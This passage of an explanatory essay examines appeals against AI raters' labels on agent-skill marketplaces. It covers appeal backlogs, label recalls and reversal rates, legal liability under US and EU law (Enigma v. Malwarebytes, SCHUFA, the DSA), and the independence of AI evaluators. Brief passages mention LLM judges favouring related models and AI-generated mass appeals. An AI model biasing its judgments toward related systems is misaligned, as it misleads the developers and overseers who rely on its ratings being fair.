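An AI agent can write a plausible appeal in seconds, while a person might need 15 minutes to check it. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills as suspicious in the May snapshot. If a tenth of their developers appealed, one reviewer would need about 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, to check the appeals at that rate. Even honest developers could create this backlog by telling their agents to appeal every warning.

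Ordinary growth can slow reviews. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, which covers bans of human users' accounts, says to expect slower replies than normal because of a recent launch and more e-mail. It doesn't give a typical waiting time.

A marketplace could accept one open appeal per version and require each appeal to address a specific finding. A program can enforce both rules without judging the appeal. Staff could review appeals against blocks before appeals against warnings, and appeals for widely used skills before those for rarely installed ones. A refundable deposit would deter mass appeals but also developers with little money, so the first appeal should not require one.

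Grouping appeals by the rule that caused the label would save even more time. If a reviewer finds that a rule is wrong, the marketplace can recheck every skill the rule affected, including those whose developers never appealed. AI can help sort and group the appeals, but if it could also reject them without human review, the developer might again be appealing to a model that shares the original rater's mistake.

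### Recalling a wrong label

A successful appeal achieves little if other services keep using the old label. ClawHub's public API returns a skill's current verdict, reason codes, the version of the moderation engine and the time of the last update, according to OpenClaw. A service that checks the API before every installation will get a correction immediately, but one that copied the label into its own blocklist won't get it unless it checks again or someone notifies its operator.

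Raters should keep a list of the services that receive their labels and send each one a correction when a label changes. The correction should identify the skill and version, give the old and new labels, and explain whether the original label was wrong or the developer has fixed the skill. If the label was wrong, services should delete every copy of it and lift any penalty against the developer that was based on it. If the developer fixed the skill, the old version should stay blocked.

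Withdrawing a "benign" label is more urgent, because people may already be using the skill. Users or their agents have to be told to stop using the harmful version, because a safe replacement may not reach all of them. ClawHub's tool lets users *pin* a skill, which stops updates from changing it, so a user who had pinned the harmful version would keep it.

The rater should keep withdrawn labels in its records, as ERC-8004 does with withdrawn feedback. Deleting them would make it impossible to count past mistakes. But a skill's public page shouldn't prominently display an accusation that turned out to be false.

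### What a reversal rate measures

The *reversal rate* is the share of appeals that end with a changed label. It depends heavily on who appeals, so it doesn't reliably measure a rater's accuracy. The example rater from the section on error rates flagged 80 skills, of which 48 were harmless and 32 harmful. The table shows three possible outcomes if the reviewer always decides correctly.

| Who appeals | Harmless skills appealed | Harmful skills appealed | Reversal rate |
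|---|---|---|---|
| Half of honest developers, few attackers | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Half of honest developers, all attackers | 24 | 32 | 43% |
| Few honest developers, few attackers | 6 | 3 | 67% |

The rater is the same in all three rows. A high reversal rate may mean that the rater is poor, or that only developers with very strong cases appeal. A low rate may mean that the rater is accurate, that attackers appeal automatically, or that the reviewer approves whatever the rater decided.

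Reversals can still give a minimum error rate for the rater's flags. In the first row, 24 of the 80 flags were reversed, so if the reviewer was right, at least 30% of the flags were wrong. Reversals give no information about the harmful skills that the rater missed, because no attacker will appeal a "benign" label.

K-Dense checked every critical finding in its July scan, which avoided the problem of self-selection. But it was judging accusations against its own library, so an outside reviewer might have upheld some of them. Kassis and colleagues also mention a genuine fault, flagged by a related rule, that K-Dense had already fixed. A reversal rate should count such cases separately, because fixing a fault doesn't make the original finding wrong.

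A marketplace can correct for self-selection by also reviewing a random sample of labels that nobody appealed. In the first row, 53 flagged skills had no appeal, and 24 of them, or 45%, were harmless. The marketplace could estimate that number from a large enough sample and add it to the 24 reversals to get close to the true total of 48. Average review times can also mislead if they cover only closed cases, because they leave out the appeals that are still waiting, which may be the slowest.

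## Who is legally responsible for a wrong label

An AI system can't sue over its label, because neither American nor European law treats it as a legal person. The claim belongs to whoever lost something, whether the developer who lost sales, the operator whose agent lost access, or the user whose transaction failed. That much is settled, but the leading court cases are about antivirus software and credit scores, so most of what follows about AI raters is inferred from them.

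Suppose a small French developer sells an invoicing skill. A security company's AI rater wrongly labels the skill malicious, one marketplace blocks it, and a second displays the same label. The developer could try to sue the security company for making the false statement, the first marketplace for acting on it, and the second for repeating it. The developer probably has a contract with each marketplace, though the terms may let the marketplace remove skills freely. It has no contract with the security company, so it needs another legal ground for that claim.

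Liability for wrong blocks makes a marketplace less ready to block, but only slightly if few developers can afford to sue. In the earlier example, the marketplace stood to lose $20,000 from a harmful skill and $50 from a wrong block, so it blocked any skill with more than a 0.25% chance of being harmful. That threshold would be 4.8% if the marketplace also counted the developer's $950 loss. If one wronged developer in ten recovers the loss in court, a wrong block costs the marketplace $50 + 0.1 × $950 = $145 on average, and the threshold rises only to 145 ÷ 20,145, or 0.7%.

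### Immunity for blocking in the United States

The closest American case is between Enigma and Malwarebytes, two companies that sell software for removing malware. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, from June 2024, sets out Enigma's account. For eight years, Malwarebytes' software did not flag Enigma's programs. On 5 October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began labelling two Enigma products as threats and quarantining them. Users could restore the products by hand, but Malwarebytes quarantined them again at the next launch.

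Enigma sued two days later, alleging that Malwarebytes was retaliating over another lawsuit. Malwarebytes had announced that it was getting tougher on unwanted programs in general. In December Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software, and Malwarebytes then labelled all of Enigma's websites malicious. When Enigma's affiliate later asked Malwarebytes to reconsider its label for a newer product, Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation and did not change the label.

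Malwarebytes relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits. One part protects both services that block material they consider objectionable and companies that supply the tools to block it. A district judge dismissed Enigma's case on this ground in 2017. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it 2–1, according to MediaPost's *Anti-Malware Company Must Face Suit For Blocking 'SpyHunter,' Court Rules*. The majority held that the immunity doesn't cover blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus", meaning a wish to harm a competitor. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal.

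A marketplace that blocks the invoicing skill and sells no invoicing software of its own would therefore probably keep its immunity, even if the label is wrong. A security company whose rater blocks a rival's security skill would have a much weaker claim to immunity.

It is harder to say whose animus counts when the rater is an AI. A language model has no commercial motive, so a developer suing over a label would have to look for animus in the company's decisions. The company could write a prompt or set a cut-off that hurts a rival, much as Enigma says Malwarebytes did with its new criteria. It could also leave a label in place after learning that it was wrong. A judge model's tendency to rate related models more favourably probably wouldn't be enough to show animus, but a provider that had measured this tendency and still used the model against competitors would find it hard to claim that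 the harm was accidental. No ruling in the Enigma case covers any of these situations.

Another part of Section 230 protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The second marketplace in the example could use this defence because it only displays the security company's verdict, but the security company couldn't because it produced that verdict. ClawHub was closer to the second marketplace in February 2026, when it relied on VirusTotal's scanner, than it is now that its own ClawScan gives the final verdict. ClawScan runs on an OpenAI model, but ClawHub chooses the instructions and the evidence, so ClawHub would struggle to argue that OpenAI provided the label. How far Section 230 covers AI-generated text is still unsettled.

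### "Malicious" can be a statement of fact

After the 2019 ruling, the district judge dismissed the case again, this time because he considered the labels opinions. Enigma was suing under the Lanham Act, which prohibits false statements of fact in advertising but doesn't cover opinions. The Ninth Circuit majority disagreed with him about two of the three labels in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). It held that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company applies them to software, because the software either contains malicious files or doesn't. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to prove true or false.

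The majority relied on dictionary definitions of malware, which require that somebody wrote the software with harmful intent. Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that software features fall on a spectrum with no verifiable line between malicious and harmless programs. He warned that security companies could now face liability whenever a court disagreed with their classifications.

Both judges have a point about skills. Whether a skill sends saved passwords to a stranger is a fact that a sandbox can often establish. But ClawHub has used "malicious" for a skill that openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs, and reasonable people could disagree about that label. Under the majority's definition, a rater should also avoid calling a careless developer's skill malicious, because the label implies an intent that the rater may be unable to prove.

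The majority also drew on *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case about a guide to nutritional supplements. There, the court treated the guide's five-star ratings as opinions but held that its "Medal of Achievement" certification could be a factual claim because it was based on checkable criteria. The table applies these rulings to AI labels. The middle column is Ninth Circuit law, and the last column is inference.

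| AI label | Closest wording in the Ninth Circuit's cases | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | "Malicious" and "threat" can be factual | Factual, if a security rater applies it to software |
| Suspicious | "Potentially unwanted program" is too vague | Opinion, unless it comes with a checkable reason |
| Benign | A certification with checkable criteria can be factual | Factual, if it means that the skill passed a stated test |
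| Three stars out of five | A five-star rating is an opinion | Opinion |

A provider that gives reasons for its labels may take on more legal risk, because a specific claim such as "suspicious because it sends passwords to an outside server" is easier to disprove than "suspicious" alone. Developers need those reasons to correct an error, but a cautious company lawyer might prefer to leave them out.

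A provider could try to avoid liability for a wrong label by writing "our AI flagged this skill as malicious", which is true even if the skill is harmless. This may not work, because the Lanham Act also covers literally true statements that are likely to mislead customers.

### When a label counts as advertising

To win under the Lanham Act, a plaintiff must show that a false label appeared in commercial advertising or promotion, deceived a substantial part of its audience, and was likely to influence purchases. The label must also have crossed state lines and injured the plaintiff. In 2024, the Northern District of California rejected, at least for the time being, Malwarebytes's argument that labels inside its own product weren't advertising. Enigma had alleged that the labels were part of a sales pitch because they appeared in a free trial, beside a button inviting users to upgrade.

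The district court said earlier cases were different because they involved more neutral information. In one of them, another court had compared free software that revealed secretly installed programs to a magazine that reviews consumer goods. A marketplace that puts a plain warning on a skill's page and sells nothing beside it looks more like the magazine, while a security company that shows a "malicious" verdict beside an offer of paid protection is closer to Malwarebytes.

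Enigma could support its claim of deception with cancelled orders and hundreds of complaints from customers who believed its products were malware. A skill developer therefore has reason to keep users' messages about a wrong label. Malwarebytes argued that no reasonable customer would have misunderstood, because it had published its definitions and criteria, but the court considered it too early to decide that question. An AI rater's provider therefore can't assume that publishing its criteria will defeat a lawsuit.

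The Ninth Circuit allowed Enigma's state-law claim against Malwarebytes for interference with business relations, but rejected its claim for interference with contracts because Enigma's customers had cancelled their subscriptions without breaching them. To win on the surviving claim under New York law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant acted solely out of malice or used dishonest, unfair or improper means. An honest mistake by an AI rater probably wouldn't meet that standard.

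In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, the law professor Goldman strongly criticises the 2024 order. He argues that because the same label appears in the free trial and the paid version, it would be advertising before the purchase but make little sense as advertising afterwards. He compares this to a publisher's book that attacks a rival, and asks whether the attack becomes an advertisement once the publisher gives away an excerpt. Goldman wasn't neutral, since he mentions in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that he helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' appeal to the Supreme Court.

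Goldman expects most security companies to stop labelling one another's products as threats, even when the labels are right. If he is correct, users would lose protection from malware that poses as a security tool. AI raters have a related problem because they raise many false alarms about security skills, whose developers are the most likely to compete with the rater's provider. A company could reduce the risk by sending those cases to an outside reviewer instead of leaving them unlabelled.

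All of these rulings concern whether Enigma's allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit. By the June 2024 order, nearly eight years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether the labels were false. Goldman assumed the case would go to the Ninth Circuit a third time. Few developers of a free or cheap skill could afford to litigate for that long.

### When a score is itself the decision in the European Union

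Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

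In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether this right applies to the company that produces a score or only to the one that acts on it. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

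The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. A different ruling might have left neither company responsible for the result, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say that it hadn't refused the loan. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

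By analogy, an AI rater couldn't escape responsibility by calling its labels advice if twenty services use them to block automatically. But the judgment is about credit scores for natural persons. It could plausibly extend to an individual developer whose account a marketplace suspends because of an automated abuse score, especially if the developer makes a living there. A label for a skill is a harder case, because a court would first have to decide whether the label is information about the developer or only about the software. The French company in the example has no rights under Article 22 because it isn't a natural person.

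The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be.

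This fits the evidence on AI raters well. Copying the reason an LLM judge outputs into a letter might not explain the procedure "actually applied". Changing one fact at a time and rerunning the LLM judge is close to what the court suggested. If an AI rater combines an LLM judge's verdict with fixed rules, the explanation would presumably have to cover both. No court has yet ruled on either point in a case involving an LLM judge.

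A scoring company can't refuse the request just by claiming that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An AI rater with secret detection rules could use a similar arrangement when companies ask for explanations, although the GDPR gives companies no right to this.

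### Rules that companies can use

The French company can turn to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. It protects *recipients* of online services, who can be people or companies. A skill marketplace very probably counts as an online platform because it stores developers' skills and offers them to the public. The marketplace doesn't have to be based in the EU if it serves users there.

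When a platform removes a developer's content or reduces its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, Article 17 requires the platform to give the developer a clear statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule the platform applied, and how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the developer has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. A marketplace that answered every appeal by running the same AI rater again would break this rule.

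The developer can then take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the fees if the developer wins. The decision isn't binding, and the developer can still go to court. Article 54 allows claims for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but such a claim concerns how the platform handled the label. A platform that followed every step could still mislabel the skill without breaching the DSA.

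Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and settlement rules but must still give reasons. The exemption covers companies with fewer than 50 employees and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of at most €10 million. A warning such as "suspicious" may fall outside Article 17 if the skill stays as visible as before.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 gives similar rights to businesses that sell to EU consumers through a platform. The platform must explain a restriction by the time it takes effect, and must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to a business entirely. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation, while keeping some provisions until 2032, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package would also change Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can use a fully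 automated decision to enter into a contract even if a person could have made the decision. These proposals become law only if the European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopt them, so a developer has to check which version applied on the day of the block.

The table shows which rules could help in two common situations. Its answers are all inferences, because none of the laws mentions AI systems that rate other AI systems.

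| | Marketplace removes a skill | Website or bank turns an agent away |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, for an individual developer | Possibly, if the decision is about the customer using the agent |
| Digital Services Act | Probably | Probably not, since the website doesn't host the agent |
| Platform-to-business regulation | Probably, for a business that sells the skill to consumers | Probably not |

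A company whose agent can't enter websites is therefore worse off than one whose skill disappears from a marketplace. It may have to rely on a contract, on competition law if the company blocking its agent is dominant, or on national laws against disparaging a competitor. None of these gives it a right to a quick explanation.

### Who checks the evaluators

Organisations that evaluate AI models have begun writing standards for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published one called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 is voluntary, so failing to meet it does not by itself break the law.

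The standard became more important in September 2026, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, had published best practices for outside evaluators in July, but these are also only guidance.

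Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He was not persuaded, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1.

The clearest gap concerns employment. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company they evaluate or its direct competitors. Somebody who left the company last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one case, an evaluator on the nonprofit METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this,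 so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required. That is to METR's credit, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have followed the same checklist without disclosing the job talks.

A second loophole is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prohibit a rival from controlling the evaluator, although it does prohibit control by the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and was chosen by OpenAI as an outside assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American guidelines on heart disease are stricter. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

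The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), partly closes this gap. It says that no leading AI company should own or govern evaluators working inside AI companies, which would rule out ownership or governance by a rival. These evaluators also shouldn't have other significant business with the leading companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. A minority investment such as Anthropic's in Goodfire might still be acceptable, since it needn't amount to ownership or governance.

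Other conflicts are harder to remove. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to rate the current one leniently, even if it discloses the conflict. The provider of an AI rater has the same incentive if a marketplace can end its contract for flagging too many popular skills.

AEF-1 is meant for organisations that carry out evaluations, and the provisions Bak-Coleman quotes deal with their staff, owners and funding. These would apply to an organisation that uses an LLM judge but don't seem to cover the judge itself. An evaluator with no financial ties to OpenAI could use an OpenAI model to grade another OpenAI model and still answer no to the question about employment. Given the evidence that some judges favour themselves or related models, a checklist for automated evaluation should cover who developed the judge, whether that company also developed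 the rated system or a competitor to it, and whether anyone has tested the judge for bias in either direction. The EU's DSA leaves the same gap, because a marketplace's statement of reasons must disclose the use of automation but doesn't have to name the model or the company that made it.
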